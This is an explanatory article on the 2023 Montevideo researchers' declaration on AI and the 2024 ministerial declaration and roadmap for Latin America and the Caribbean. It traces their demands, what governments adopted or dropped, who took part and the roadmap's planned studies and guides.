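# The Montevideo Declarations on Artificial Intelligence, 2023 and 2024

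## What are the Montevideo declarations on AI, and why were they made in that city?

Two texts called the Montevideo Declaration deal with artificial intelligence (AI) in Latin America. AI researchers wrote the first in March 2023, during a scientific meeting in the Uruguayan capital. Ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean approved the second in the same city in October 2024, together with a plan of work. Both groups start from human rights and want the region to have more say over the technology, so the texts are easy to confuse.

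The 2023 researchers' declaration, dated 10 March, is titled "Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact in Latin America". The researchers had gathered at Khipu, the Latin American Meeting in Artificial Intelligence, for a week of advanced teaching and research talks. KHIPU's *Strengthening Artificial Intelligence in Latin America* (2025), the organisers' account of the week, reports that they presented the declaration at the closing ceremony to urge governments and companies to put AI at the service of people. The organisers also call it a letter, which is a fair description because the researchers were appealing to people with more power than they had.

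The ministers' text is the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), from the Second Ministerial and High-Level Authorities Summit on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which met on 3 and 4 October 2024. Government representatives wrote it and addressed it mainly to themselves. They approved a common roadmap, gave tasks to a working group of their own officials and asked Uruguay to lead it. Neither text is legally binding.

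Other Montevideo declarations exist, since diplomats often name a text after the city where they agree on it. Representatives of national archives produced one, Iberarchivos' *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024). Two others are closer in subject to the AI declarations. CEPAL's *Montevideo declaration. Building together in the digital age* (2022) came from a ministerial conference on the information society, less than four months before the researchers wrote theirs. (CEPAL is the United Nations economic commission for the region.) The Internet Governance Forum's *Fourth Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026) includes a "Declaración de Montevideo" by parliamentarians as an annex. Readers who find only the name in a policy document may need the date to tell which declaration it means.

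### From Khipu to Santo Domingo

Five meetings make up the sequence:

- **6–10 March 2023, Montevideo.** Khipu met for the second time, and participants presented the 2023 researchers' declaration on the last day.
- **23–24 October 2023, Santiago, Chile.** Ministers and senior officials held the first regional summit on the ethics of AI. They adopted the Santiago Declaration, in Spanish the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), and set up an intergovernmental Working Group with Chile at its head.
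- **8–9 August 2024, Cartagena de Indias, Colombia.** Representatives of 17 countries agreed on a further declaration, which Colombia's technology ministry published (MinTIC (2024) has the list of countries).
- **3–4 October 2024, Montevideo.** The second regional summit on the ethics of AI approved the 2024 ministers' declaration and the 2024 roadmap.
- **25–26 June 2026, Santo Domingo, Dominican Republic.** The third summit approved a new roadmap for 2026–2027, as the OECD's entry *Declaración de Montevideo* records in its catalogue of AI policies.

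The meetings in Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo belong to one numbered series, which UNESCO (the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture) supports with CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. The Cartagena meeting was separate, but officials there praised the Santiago process and looked ahead to the Montevideo summit.

The two Montevideo texts have a documented link through a summit in Santiago, Chile. Ministers there took wording from the 2023 researchers' declaration, crediting it in footnotes, and created the Working Group whose roadmap the governments approved a year later. The ministers also drew on United Nations resolutions and UNESCO's work.

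### What a non-binding declaration can do

The 2024 ministers' declaration creates no duties in international law, unlike a treaty, which binds the states that consent to it. It has no ratification clause and no penalties. In the full Spanish text, the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), the ministers stressed each country's power to set its own policies according to its interests, priorities and national circumstances. A government that did nothing about the roadmap would break no law and could not be sued under the declaration. Every parliament in the region stayed free to regulate AI differently or not at all.

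Ministers can use such a text to organise themselves. In Santiago they promised that each country would name a contact person, and they asked Chile to convene a working meeting in the first half of 2024. In Montevideo they made the summits annual, confirmed the Working Group as a permanent forum and told it to write its own terms of reference. They also recorded an offer by UNESCO and CAF to serve as technical secretariat and to help with money and expertise. These commitments are modest, but it is easier for an outsider to check whether they were kept than to check a promise to respect human dignity.

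The wording on law is much more cautious. The countries in Santiago agreed to begin analyzing whether they needed new legal frameworks for AI. They set up the Working Group "with a view to" an intergovernmental council on AI, which leaves open whether the council will ever exist. Such cautious wording lets governments with little in common sign the same document. Argentina and Cuba are both on the Cartagena list, and getting them both to join a treaty with inspections and sanctions would probably have been much harder.

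The 2023 researchers' declaration has even less institutional support. The researchers set up no committee or follow-up meeting, and they had no budgets or ministries to direct. In the version that Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, reported that month, they proposed creating criteria for classifying AI systems by risk, but others would have to write and apply them. Such an appeal has an effect only if people with authority take it up. Otherwise, it leaves a record of what a group of specialists thought at the time and some wording that others can reuse.

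### UNESCO's Recommendation, CAF and AGESIC

The governments' texts draw on UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a voluntary document that its member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It sets out values, principles and policy actions for the whole life of an AI system, from design to retirement, and leaves each state to decide how to carry them out. In Santiago the ministers welcomed it as an important reference for international consensus and said that countries would take its principles into account in their own policies. The regional declarations are also voluntary, so this commitment is legally weak, but it gives some twenty governments a shared vocabulary.

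UNESCO also offers the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), which uses a questionnaire to assess how prepared a country is to apply the Recommendation. In the 2024 ministers' declaration, the governments called the RAM useful for understanding each country's situation and wanted every country in Latin America and the Caribbean to complete it, to produce a diagnosis of the whole region. In Uruguay, UNESCO engaged Carolina Aguerre, a professor at the Catholic University of Uruguay, to support the assessment. By June 2023 Aguerre was taking part in a government discussion of the country's AI strategy, and the programme of the October 2024 summit scheduled fifteen minutes for her to present the finished Uruguayan report.

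CAF has provided both money and advice. It has supported governments that want help designing national AI policies, and it wrote a practical guide to the subject, which the ministers commended in 2024. It also organised the Montevideo summit with UNESCO and AGESIC (CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Latin America*).

AGESIC, part of the office of the President, is Uruguay's agency for electronic government and the information and knowledge society. It wrote the country's first AI strategy in late 2018 and early 2019. The strategy covered only the use of AI in digital government. Javier Barreiro, who had promoted it as AGESIC's technology director, later explained that the agency had considered a wider scope but decided against it because its powers were limited and the task was complex.

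### Why Montevideo?

Before the first Khipu meeting, held in November 2019, the organisers told the press that they had picked Uruguay for its strategic location relative to three of Latin America's largest technology hubs, Chile, Brazil and Argentina (KHIPU (2019)). KHIPU's *Latin American Meeting In Artificial Intelligence*, the announcement for the 2023 meeting, gives the dates, venue and aims of the week but no reason for the location. The earlier reason may still have applied, since the geography had not changed.

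There is even less evidence of why Montevideo was chosen in 2024. The Santiago Declaration names no host for a second summit, and CAF's programme for the Montevideo meeting does not explain the venue. Montevideo was chosen at some point in the ten months between Santiago and Cartagena, since the Cartagena text already places the second summit there. The choice of the next host is better documented. The programme set aside 15 minutes on the last morning for approving the declaration and agreeing on the next venue. Dominican Today's *Dominican Republic to host third AI Ethics Ministerial Summit* (2024) reports that the 20 countries present unanimously chose the Dominican Republic.

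What remains is a set of circumstances that made Montevideo a convenient host. None of them is a known cause.

The 2023 researchers' declaration has Montevideo in its title because Khipu was held there that week. The main host was the engineering faculty of the Universidad de la República, Uruguay's large public university. The faculty had also hosted the first Khipu in 2019, when the organisers received more than 900 applications and expected about 320 people in all. Two Uruguayan state companies, the telecommunications firm ANTEL and the electricity firm UTE, were among the sponsors that year. Aiala Rosá, who leads the faculty's natural language processing group, said in 2023 that the faculty had worked on AI for many years and that the turnout at Khipu was no accident. Khipu has no permanent tie to Montevideo, and its 2027 edition will be in São Paulo.

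The governments' summit had different local connections. The closest dates from mid-2023, when AGESIC was revising the national AI strategy with CAF and UNESCO, the same partners with which it ran the summit fifteen months later. AGESIC held two large discussion sessions, on 28 June and 6 July. Its report on them, *Mesa de diálogo "Inteligencia Artificial"* (2023), lists participants from ministries, state banks, universities, civil society groups and companies such as Microsoft. AGESIC's director, Hebert Paguas, opened the first session alongside a senior executive of CAF and the head of social and human sciences at UNESCO's regional office. Staff of all three organisations then moderated the groups and took the notes.

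María Inés Fariello and Federico Lecumberry of the Universidad de la República, who had both signed the 2023 researchers' declaration, also attended AGESIC's sessions. Fariello asked for audits of the algorithms in use and for care with systems that outsiders had trained on unknown data. Her concern resembles the declaration's concern about sovereignty, and she raised it with Uruguayan officials in person less than four months after Khipu. Ana Tuduri of Data Uruguay, a civil society group, said that the existing strategy's goals were broad and that they needed measurable targets and somebody responsible for each measure.

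On 30 June, between the two large sessions, AGESIC brought together a smaller group of experts with a moderator from CAF. AGESIC's separate report under the same title (2023) is the best evidence that Uruguayan officials wanted an international role. Virginia Pardo, the agency's director for the information society, said that it was working on Uruguay's place in the world and hoped to show other countries that Uruguay was credible on AI. She said the signs of this included the country's adherence to the UNESCO Recommendation and CAF's support. Barreiro was less hopeful and remarked on how little capacity Uruguay has to put subjects on the international agenda. Neither of them mentioned a summit, but hosting a regional one would be a sensible motive, since it is one way for a country of some three and a half million people to influence that agenda.

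The international organisations also had staff in Uruguay. UNESCO has an office in Montevideo, whose director was among the closing speakers in October 2024. The office had already co-published UNESCO's *Inteligencia Artificial centrada en los Pueblos Indígenas* (2023), a report on AI and Indigenous peoples in the region. CAF has a country office in Uruguay. Local staff make a large meeting easier to arrange, but both organisations have offices elsewhere in the region, so their presence does little by itself to explain the choice of Montevideo.

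Uruguay's parliament had meanwhile brought another AI meeting to Montevideo, the Second World Summit of Committees of the Future, held on 25–27 September 2023, a month before the ministers met in Santiago. Committees of the future are parliamentary bodies that look at long-term change, and Finland had hosted their first world summit. The parliament organised the second with the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world association of national parliaments, on the theme of democracy, AI and parliaments. The concept note, reprinted by a Mexican Senate research centre in Centro de Estudios Internacionales Gilberto Bosques' *II Cumbre Mundial de Comisiones del Futuro* (2023), covers how parliaments should regulate AI and whether they should use it in their own work. The organisers also planned to open a regional seat of the Union in Montevideo during the summit, according to the *Agenda Final II Cumbre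 Mundial de Comisiones de Futuro 2023* (2023). The summit was for legislators and had a different organiser and guest list, so it is weak evidence about why the ministers came a year later. It does show that AI diplomacy in Montevideo involved more than one government agency.

Uruguay's link with Chile may have mattered more. In 2023 and 2024 AGESIC coordinated a technical group on AI policy with Chile's science ministry and its national AI centre, under the regional digital agenda for which CEPAL is the secretariat (CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024)). The group was separate from the Working Group set up in Santiago, but through it officials of the two countries were already running a regional discussion of AI together while Chile led the Working Group. In October 2024 the ministers thanked Chile and handed the leadership to Uruguay.

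## What did AI researchers ask for in Montevideo in March 2023, and who took it up?

The 2023 researchers' declaration has seven statements and a closing passage. Its signatories wanted AI to serve people, wanted power to stop systems with unacceptable risks, and wanted Latin Americans to help build the technology rather than only supply data for it. Seven months later, ministers copied two of its passages into the Santiago Declaration but left out its firmest demands.

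### Khipu 2023

Khipu was mainly a school for machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. KHIPU gives three aims for the week: advanced training, closer ties among Latin American researchers, who often do not know one another, and more awareness of how AI could benefit the region. Several lecturers worked for Google, DeepMind or Apple, so this was not a gathering of people hostile to the large technology companies.

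Sponsors paid the week's full cost of US$266,835. The organisers count 20 sponsors, but their breakdown by tier adds up to 22. Catering and social events took 45% of the money, and travel and hotels for students and speakers took 35%. Registration was free, and Khipu covered the travel of 115 people, all from Latin America. Uruguay's Presidencia de la República (2023) declared the meeting of national interest in February, when it expected about 350 people. This was support for the event rather than for the Montevideo Declaration, which did not yet exist.

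A few days before the meeting, the organisers sent participants a short survey asking why Latin American cultural diversity is important for AI. Replies came from 44 cities and 13 Latin American countries, with a few from Europe, Africa and the United States. Most respondents said the region is culturally very diverse, that it generates data for AI but has too small a part in developing it, and that diversity is crucial for fairness. The question presupposes that diversity matters, so the replies are weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, but the organisers say the survey prompted the declaration.

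On Friday 10 March the participants moved to Montevideo's Teatro Solís for a free closing event open to the public and the press. Peter Norvig, a researcher at Google, gave the main address. He then joined a round table on how and why to foster AI in Latin America, moderated by Luciana Benotti of Argentina's Universidad Nacional de Córdoba. Participants presented the declaration at this event.

### The demands

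The first two statements are general principles that few governments would openly reject. The researchers say that technology must serve people, and that the priority should be better living and working conditions, health and wellbeing. They also say that anyone who deploys AI must follow human rights principles, respect and represent cultural, geographic, economic, ideological and religious differences, and avoid reinforcing stereotypes or deepening inequality.

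The third statement would be harder to accept. The researchers want designers to assess and reduce a system's risks during design, and to keep its environmental impact small. They also want instruments to prevent and detect unacceptable risks early, and even to suspend the deployment of technologies that carry them. They do not say who would order a suspension or what would make a risk unacceptable. Fundación Vía Libre gave an example of a problematic use, facial recognition in public spaces, which several cities in the region had tried. This example does not appear in the declaration.

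The researchers proposed classifying AI systems by risk. In the closing passage, they say that clear and transparent criteria would help public policy protect the common good without blocking the benefits. Inria Chile, the Chilean branch of a French research institute, reported that the signatories had committed to producing these criteria, but the text says only "we propose". Fernando Schapachnik, a signatory from the Universidad de Buenos Aires, explained the idea to the journalist Bruno Massare (2023) in *Automatización y dependencia*. He pointed to the pharmaceutical industry as proof that innovation and regulation can coexist, and he wanted AI systems checked before release, for instance for unacceptable bias. He also thought a supranational rulebook combined with a local regulator would be desirable, but the declaration proposes neither.

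The researchers ask that any rise in productivity from AI also improve working conditions and the quality of employment, with special attention to the most vulnerable people. They also want active measures against unemployment and insecure work. The link between productivity and job quality is the declaration's most ambitious economic demand, but the text offers no mechanism to stop employers from keeping the gains from automation as profit or passing them to customers as lower prices. Massare mentions company quotas and compulsory retraining as options under debate at the time. Schapachnik expected AI's effect on employment to be especially strong in Latin America because of the quality of its jobs and the difficulty of retraining its workers. He added that an imperfect system can replace someone if it is good enough.

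In the fifth statement, the researchers argue that human behaviour depends on context, so people who design and train AI models should take cultural diversity into account or risk leaving out Latin America's heritage. One practical response is EDIA, a project presented at Khipu. According to a participant from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP, 2023), it helps social scientists and other specialists in the region look for stereotypes in language models and in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words. Khipu's diversity committee later recommended considering Spanish and Portuguese as well as English at future meetings, because language might be keeping some applicants away and limiting what participants learned.

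### Raw data and cheap annotation

The sixth statement is the most specific to the region. The researchers want AI for Latin America to be made "for and with" Latin Americans, who should take part in research and development and not only produce raw data or low-value manual annotations. Annotation means labelling examples so that a program can learn from them. A graduate in Caracas might earn a small sum for each photograph in which she marks the pedestrians. A company abroad would use thousands of these labels to train a model and could then sell the product in Venezuela. Most of the profit, the skilled jobs and the decisions about how the model works would remain outside the country.

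Work of this general kind is common enough in the region for researchers to have surveyed it. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) draws on questionnaires and interviews with people who prepared data to train, test and check AI systems, 220 of them in Argentina, 477 in Brazil and 214 in Venezuela. The study found that these workers had low pay and insecure conditions despite high levels of education, with differences between the three countries, and it linked the work to economic hardship and informal employment.

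Benotti compared the arrangement to exporting grain and importing prepared food. She told Massare that countries would at some point have to discuss how to tax companies on their profits from the region's data. The declaration does not propose a tax. It objects to a division of labour in which the region does little besides annotation, but it does not oppose annotation work itself, which may be the best income available to some of the people who do it.

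Benotti thought the alternative was affordable. She said that much software is open and that developers in the region could adapt large language models to a particular variety of Spanish, although this would take more trained specialists. *On the missing data layer and a potential solution* (2026) still describes Latin America as a consumer of models that others build, train and evaluate elsewhere. It adds that the region lacks the datasets to train its own models and the benchmarks to test foreign ones.

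### Sovereignty and honesty

In the seventh statement, the researchers call it imperative to strengthen the sovereignty of Latin American countries over strategic and regulatory questions about AI. They do not define sovereignty, but they go on to say that training people to the highest level and developing critical thinking, "like Khipu", are crucial to the goal. This suggests that a country needs its own experts before it can make its own decisions, which seems right but incomplete. The example is also convenient for the researchers, who were attending Khipu and name no other existing programme.

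In the closing passage, the researchers address people who build AI, including many of the signatories. They say developers should ask what social value a system brings and what risks it carries before creating it, and should be honest about its limits, without exaggerating its abilities or making empty promises. The researchers see no social value in technology that makes tasks easier for a few people while putting the dignity of many others at high risk.

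### Who signed, and how many

Fundación Vía Libre named a dozen signatories on 14 March. The best known internationally were Norvig, Stuart Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook with him, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi. Signatories from the region included Benotti and Laura Alonso Alemany of Córdoba, Federico Lecumberry and María Inés Fariello of the host university, Paola Ricaurte of Mexico's Tecnológico de Monterrey, Sandra Avila of Campinas in Brazil and Jocelyn Dunstan of Chile's Pontificia Universidad Católica. People working outside universities also signed, such as Beatriz Busaniche of Fundación Vía Libre and Fabrizio Scrollini of ILDA, an open data organisation.

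Published counts of the signatories differ. Fundación Vía Libre and Inria Chile both gave more than 100, while Khipu's later outcomes report says "over 200 KHIPU participants" wrote and signed the text. The most likely explanation is that people kept signing after the meeting. The declaration describes its signatories as "initially" gathered at Khipu, which leaves room for others to join, and Fundación Vía Libre linked to a list of supporters. Khipu's website doesn't resolve the difference, because the page advertising its 2027 meeting still gives the older figure of more than 100.

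The signatories were probably not all participants. Norvig, Benotti, Dunstan and Scrollini were on stage at the closing event, but the organisers do not name Russell or Vardi among the speakers, and those two may have signed from abroad. Inria Chile put the audience at more than 300, so if all 200 signatories had been there, roughly two-thirds of the audience would have signed. That is possible, but it seems more likely that some people signed without attending.

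### A committee in Buenos Aires

Two months after Khipu, Massare wrote that the declaration had drawn no immediate political response. Some Argentine legislators did respond that year. In *Proyecto de Resolución*, Vargas Matyi (2023) asked the Chamber of Deputies to declare the text "of interest" and reproduced all seven statements in her reasons for the request.

The chamber's science and technology committee took up her proposal on 5 September 2023. According to the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Orden del Día Nº 740* (2023), 17 deputies signed an opinion in favour. They changed the wording from a declaration of interest to an expression of satisfaction, which they called better legislative technique. A committee opinion advises the chamber and is not a vote of the full house. The resolution would have done little beyond praising the declaration, since it contained no spending and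 no rules for AI.

### What the ministers copied in Santiago

The Santiago Declaration of October 2023 is the clearest case of influence, because the ministers acknowledged it. InvestChile's *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023) puts the number of signing countries at 20. Footnotes 2 and 3 of the Santiago Declaration mark two passages as "based on" the researchers' text. In English translation, the main phrases compare as follows:

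| Place in the Santiago Declaration | 2023 researchers' declaration | Santiago Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble, paragraph 2 | It is urgent "to fully integrate the particularities of Latin American cultures" | It is urgent "to integrate the particularities of the cultures of Latin America and the Caribbean" |
| Preamble, paragraph 2 | AI conceived "for and with Latin Americans" | AI conceived "for and with the people of the region", taking account of national and regional priorities and capacities |
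| Preamble, paragraph 2 | "not only as mere producers of raw data" or of low-value annotations | The same words |
| Preamble, paragraph 5 | Deployment of AI must respect and represent cultural, geographical, economic, ideological and religious differences | The same list, in a sentence about international human rights law and UNESCO's Recommendation |

The ministers dropped "fully", added the Caribbean and noted that countries have their own priorities. Their more important change was to the last passage, which the researchers had written as a requirement for anyone deploying AI. In Santiago, the ministers used the same words in describing how human rights law and the UNESCO Recommendation can help to correct AI's harms.

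Both passages are in the preamble, where the ministers explained their reasons, and not among the 11 points that they proclaimed or the decisions that followed, such as the creation of the Working Group. Apart from the researchers' 2023 declaration, every source credited in the footnotes comes from a United Nations body, such as UNESCO. It is not clear from the footnotes who proposed using the declaration.

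The researchers were only one influence on the Santiago text. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) attributes the text's emphasis on human rights to its alignment with the UNESCO Recommendation, which predates the researchers' declaration. The passage on raw data and annotation is better evidence of the researchers' influence, because it is so specific and the ministers credited it to them alone.

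### What the ministers left out

The Santiago Declaration does not use the word "sovereignty". In point 8, the ministers said that countries could benefit from coordinated positions on AI, with a view to "autonomy and independence" in their decisions. That phrase still conveys the idea of deciding for oneself but is less explicit about state power. La Región Hoy reported that Chile's foreign minister, Alberto van Klaveren, did speak at the summit of promoting the sovereignty of the region's technological capabilities. Part of that meaning remains in point 9, where the ministers called for progress towards home-grown solutions.

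The ministers kept less of the demand about work. In point 5 they made it a priority to monitor AI's impact on workers and spoke of the need to consider forms of protection and intervention "in case" they were justified. They wanted to avoid deepening unemployment and exclusion, especially among young and vulnerable people, but they dropped the link between productivity and better jobs. A government could fulfil point 5 by collecting statistics and holding discussions.

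The ministers' declaration includes neither the researchers' call to suspend dangerous systems nor their proposal to classify systems by risk. The closest passage is in point 2, where the ministers wanted their analysis of possible new laws to seek to balance encouraging innovation with controlling risks through *ex ante* regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs. Such rules could include a power to suspend systems, but the ministers did not ask for one.

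The ministers proposed more than the researchers did on some practical matters. The ministers wanted more investment, better governance of training data and shared use of computing capacity. The researchers' text includes nothing about computing capacity, which is surprising given how much they wanted the region to build its own AI.

### The Latin American Parliament's text

Two of the demands that the ministers had dropped or softened, on sovereignty and on suspending dangerous systems, reappeared in Panama the following year. The Latin American Parliament, or Parlatino, is a regional assembly of legislators that cannot make law for its member countries. Its *Declaración*, issued on 4 July 2024 at a conference on AI, has wording very close to the researchers'. It calls for strengthening the sovereignty of states over "strategic and regulatory questions" of AI, the researchers' own phrase.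 It says that AI should serve people by improving quality of life and "working, economic, health and general wellbeing conditions", listed in the same order as in the researchers' text. It also calls for regulation to include instruments to prevent, detect in time or suspend systems whose dangers are considered unacceptable.

The legislators credited no source, but so many matching phrases are unlikely to be a coincidence. The drafters may well have worked from the researchers' text or from another document that copied it. The passages on sovereignty and suspension cannot have come from the Santiago Declaration, which contains neither. Without a footnote or a record of the drafting, the legislators' borrowing remains an inference, unlike the documented borrowing in Santiago.

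Parlatino also changed the substance. Its legislators explicitly called for regulation to cover suspension, a firmer demand than the researchers' general call for instruments. They weakened the demand on work. The researchers had wanted productivity gains to bring better conditions, while the legislators listed productivity alongside conditions and job quality as things AI should improve. They left out the complaint about raw data and annotation, which the ministers had kept, and added a demand for an international convention on AI.

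## What did governments agree in Montevideo in October 2024?

Governments approved a twelve-month plan for eleven studies, guides and other aids to AI policy, and decided who would run it. They adopted no rules for AI. They also left out the intergovernmental council on AI that they had set as a goal in Santiago a year earlier.

### What the summit inherited

In the Santiago Declaration, the ministers had given no date for the council that the Working Group was meant to prepare, although a Mediabanco article published shortly before that meeting had presented the council as a certain result. The ministers agreed only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to assist the group for two years.

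Colombia then held its own summit in Cartagena de Indias in August 2024. According to CAF (2024), the Colombian technology minister, Mauricio Lizcano, wanted the region to go from consuming technology to producing it. His ministry, MinTIC, had presented the planned declaration as a way to plan joint efforts. In the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias para la gobernanza, la construcción de ecosistemas* (2024), the governments mostly promised to exchange knowledge and good practice, for instance on AI in schools and on general-purpose models in Spanish and Portuguese. They also wanted to coordinate their positions before the United Nations adopted its Global Digital Compact that September. Cuba entered a reservation to the paragraph acknowledging international organisations, saying that some of them did not represent every country in the region.

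The Cartagena declaration overlaps with the Montevideo one in subject and shares most of its participants. The governments expected the work from Santiago and Cartagena to come together in Montevideo, where they would debate a regional roadmap.

### Who took part

The two days in Montevideo were mostly panels and talks. The ministers' session took up the second morning. CAF's programme allowed an hour and three-quarters for countries to present their priorities and forty minutes for the roadmap, including forming groups to carry it out. That left little time for drafting, and the published roadmap is dated 2 October, the day before the summit opened, so officials had evidently settled most of the text in advance.

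Companies had ninety minutes on the first afternoon, split between two panels. The first included start-ups, business groups and a sales manager from the chip company NVIDIA. The second was made up of companies linked to UNESCO's Business Council on AI ethics, which Microsoft and the Spanish telecommunications firm Telefónica co-chair. Speakers from Salesforce, Lenovo and the mobile operators' association GSMA were due to join them. OpenAI had a place on a later panel about work, which included the International Labour Organization but no trade union.

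The companies concentrated on skills. Telefónica's own account, *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, reports agreement on a call for governments and companies to publicise training, provide tools and mentoring, and connect newly trained people with jobs. The governments' roadmap also covered skills, but they had a finished version before the panel met. The companies may have influenced it earlier through UNESCO or national governments. The programme lists no company speakers for the session in which ministers approved the texts.

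The declaration refers to "the countries gathered" without naming them, and other sources differ on how many governments attended. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, names 15 in *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*: Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* and Dominican Today both give 20, while Telefónica says more than 20.

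These figures may be compatible, because the OECD introduces its list with the word "include", which suggests it may be incomplete. CAF's programme also has speakers from 15 governments in the region, but it adds Argentina and Guyana and has nobody from Cuba or Curaçao. Together the two lists give 17 governments that attended or were expected to. Some counts may also include governments from outside the region, since the programme had a speaker from the US State Department. About 20 is therefore a reasonable estimate of how many governments attended, but not of how many endorsed the declaration. Counts also differ for Cartagena, where the declaration names 17 countries and CAF reported ministers and senior officials from 15.

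Argentina's position is unclear. PORTUS Online's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Ports of Latin America and the Caribbean* (2023) includes Argentina among the 20 countries it lists for Santiago, and the country is also on the Cartagena list. The Montevideo programme listed César Gazzo Huck, Argentina's undersecretary for information technologies, as a panellist. But the OECD's list for Montevideo omits Argentina without giving a reason. Argentina may have stayed away, attended without endorsing the text, or been missed from an incomplete list. The OECD's list also omits Costa Rica, Guatemala and Suriname, which are on the Santiago and Cartagena lists, so the omission alone is weak evidence of Argentina's policy.

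### Five decisions

The governments approved the roadmap, which the 2024 ministers' declaration describes as an instrument for strengthening regional dialogue and building capacity to use AI. They also committed to keep working on its priorities, which they called guidelines for public policy.

**The ministers made the Working Group permanent.** It would meet periodically, coordinate the roadmap and propose revisions. They wanted it to coordinate with two existing regional networks, one for the digital agenda and one for electronic government, to avoid duplicating work. They gave it no authority over national governments and did not set its membership or voting rules.

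**The governments agreed to hold the summit every year.** At each one, ministers would discuss AI policy and follow up on the roadmap. Bartolomé Pujals, who led the Dominican Republic's digital innovation cabinet, wanted the next meeting to be more practical. Diario Digital reports that he proposed a session where countries would demonstrate their systems and a portfolio of cooperation projects. The third summit did not take place until June 2026, about twenty months later.

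**The governments transferred the group's leadership from Chile to Uruguay.** Uruguay was to continue the group's work and settle the procedures needed to carry out the roadmap. The declaration sets no length for Uruguay's term. In 2025 the Presidencia de Uruguay described the role as chairing and coordinating the group. Uruguay still held the role just before the Santo Domingo summit, where it was due to hand it over to the Dominican Republic.

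The governments accepted help from UNESCO and CAF, which were to act as the group's technical secretariat. That role can matter a great deal, because ministers have other work and somebody has to commission the studies and prepare the meetings.

The intergovernmental council does not appear in the declaration or the roadmap. The ministers neither cancelled it nor explained its absence. A permanent Working Group may have seemed an adequate substitute, or governments may have been unable to agree on a council. BABL AI's *Unpacking the Declaración de Santiago* later described efforts to set up a regional council as under way, but it is a company blog post and weak evidence compared with the official texts. When the Presidencia de Uruguay prepared for the Santo Domingo summit in 2026, it was still planning to hand over the chair of a working group.

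### The eleven products

The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) divides the work into five areas. The word "products" is the governments' own, and it covers quite different things:

| Area | Product | What governments would receive |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | Governance models and the evolution of regulation | A map of existing AI rules and the bodies that apply them |
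| Governance and regulation | Methodology for regulatory proposals | A method for designing rules and supervising compliance, with annual reports on regional progress |
| Governance and regulation | Coordination on AI and disinformation | A working subgroup of national institutions, with special attention to elections |
| Skills and the future of work | Framework for AI literacy | A reference list of skills to use in national strategies |
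| Skills and the future of work | AI for leaders and decision makers | A series of workshops |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Women in AI | A forum for exchanging experience and a practical guide on gender in public policy |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Racism and discrimination in public security | A regional study |
| Environment, sustainability and climate change | Disaster risks and environmental protection | A practical guide to using AI for these purposes |
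| Environment, sustainability and climate change | Environmental risks of AI | A study of water use, electricity and greenhouse gas emissions, with ways to reduce the damage |
| Infrastructure | Demand for high-performance computing | A study of needs, financing and shared use |
| Infrastructure | Data governance for training algorithms | Recommendations for national policies |

Four of the eleven are mainly studies, five are guides, methods or recommendations, and the other two are a series of workshops and a subgroup on disinformation. None is a rule that a company or ministry would have to obey.

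UNESCO and CAF promised to help countries that wanted to apply the methodology for regulatory proposals, which an official could use to draft a bill and plan how to enforce it. A minister would still have to sponsor the bill, and a parliament would have to pass it. The annual reports accompanying the methodology would cover tools such as UNESCO's readiness assessment, the RAM. Muñoz's *Inteligencia artificial* (2024) lists 13 countries in the region that had used the RAM by November 2024.

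The roadmap gave the governments 12 months to carry out the work, until October 2025 if the period began with the summit. They made an exception for the recommendations on data governance, which they expected to take longer, and set no new deadline for them. The extra time is understandable because these recommendations would have to deal with privacy and copyright as well as the data itself. The governments could also agree on other exceptions.

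The Working Group was to check progress every six months and present the results at the annual summits. The English version describes these checks as "biannual", which some readers take to mean every two years, but the Spanish text, *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética para América Latina* (2024), uses the unambiguous *semestral* (every six months).

UNESCO and CAF were to provide the money. The governments did not state a total, divide it among the products or promise contributions of their own. They had chosen the products partly according to whether technical assistance was available, so the help the two organisations could offer probably affected the choice. This made the plan easier to carry out, but it also made governments dependent on outside institutions for a programme meant to strengthen their digital sovereignty.

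### One product, step by step

The study on racism and discrimination would examine biases in AI and the use of AI in public security. The governments wanted it to consider how gender, ethnicity and income combine, since an AI system may treat poor Indigenous women differently from women or Indigenous people in general.

The Working Group would first propose a subgroup of interested countries. Its members would agree on a timetable, the scope of the study and who should be involved, with technical and financial help from UNESCO and CAF. The group would then review progress every six months and take the results to a summit.

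Suppose an interior ministry uses facial recognition to look for wanted people at railway stations. The study might report that such software wrongly flags dark-skinned women more often than other passengers, or that police have put most of the cameras in poor districts. The ministry would learn what to test for and could compare its practice with its neighbours'. It could then switch the cameras off, demand better software or carry on as before.

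The last option would be open because governments did not commit to acting on the findings. They also did not promise researchers access to police data, and a study of actual use would be much weaker without it. They asked for recommendations in the guide on disasters and the environment, but not in the study on racism.

The product still has value. Police forces seldom have an incentive to investigate their own discrimination, and the governments explicitly mentioned racism in a text they all had to accept. A regional study could also give a judge or a journalist evidence that no single ministry had wanted to collect.

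### How it compares with the researchers' declaration

The ministers had credited the 2023 researchers' declaration in Santiago, but neither their 2024 declaration nor the roadmap does so. Both also omit the complaint that Latin Americans supply raw data and cheap annotation. Some of the researchers' other concerns remain, and governments planned more specific work on a few points.

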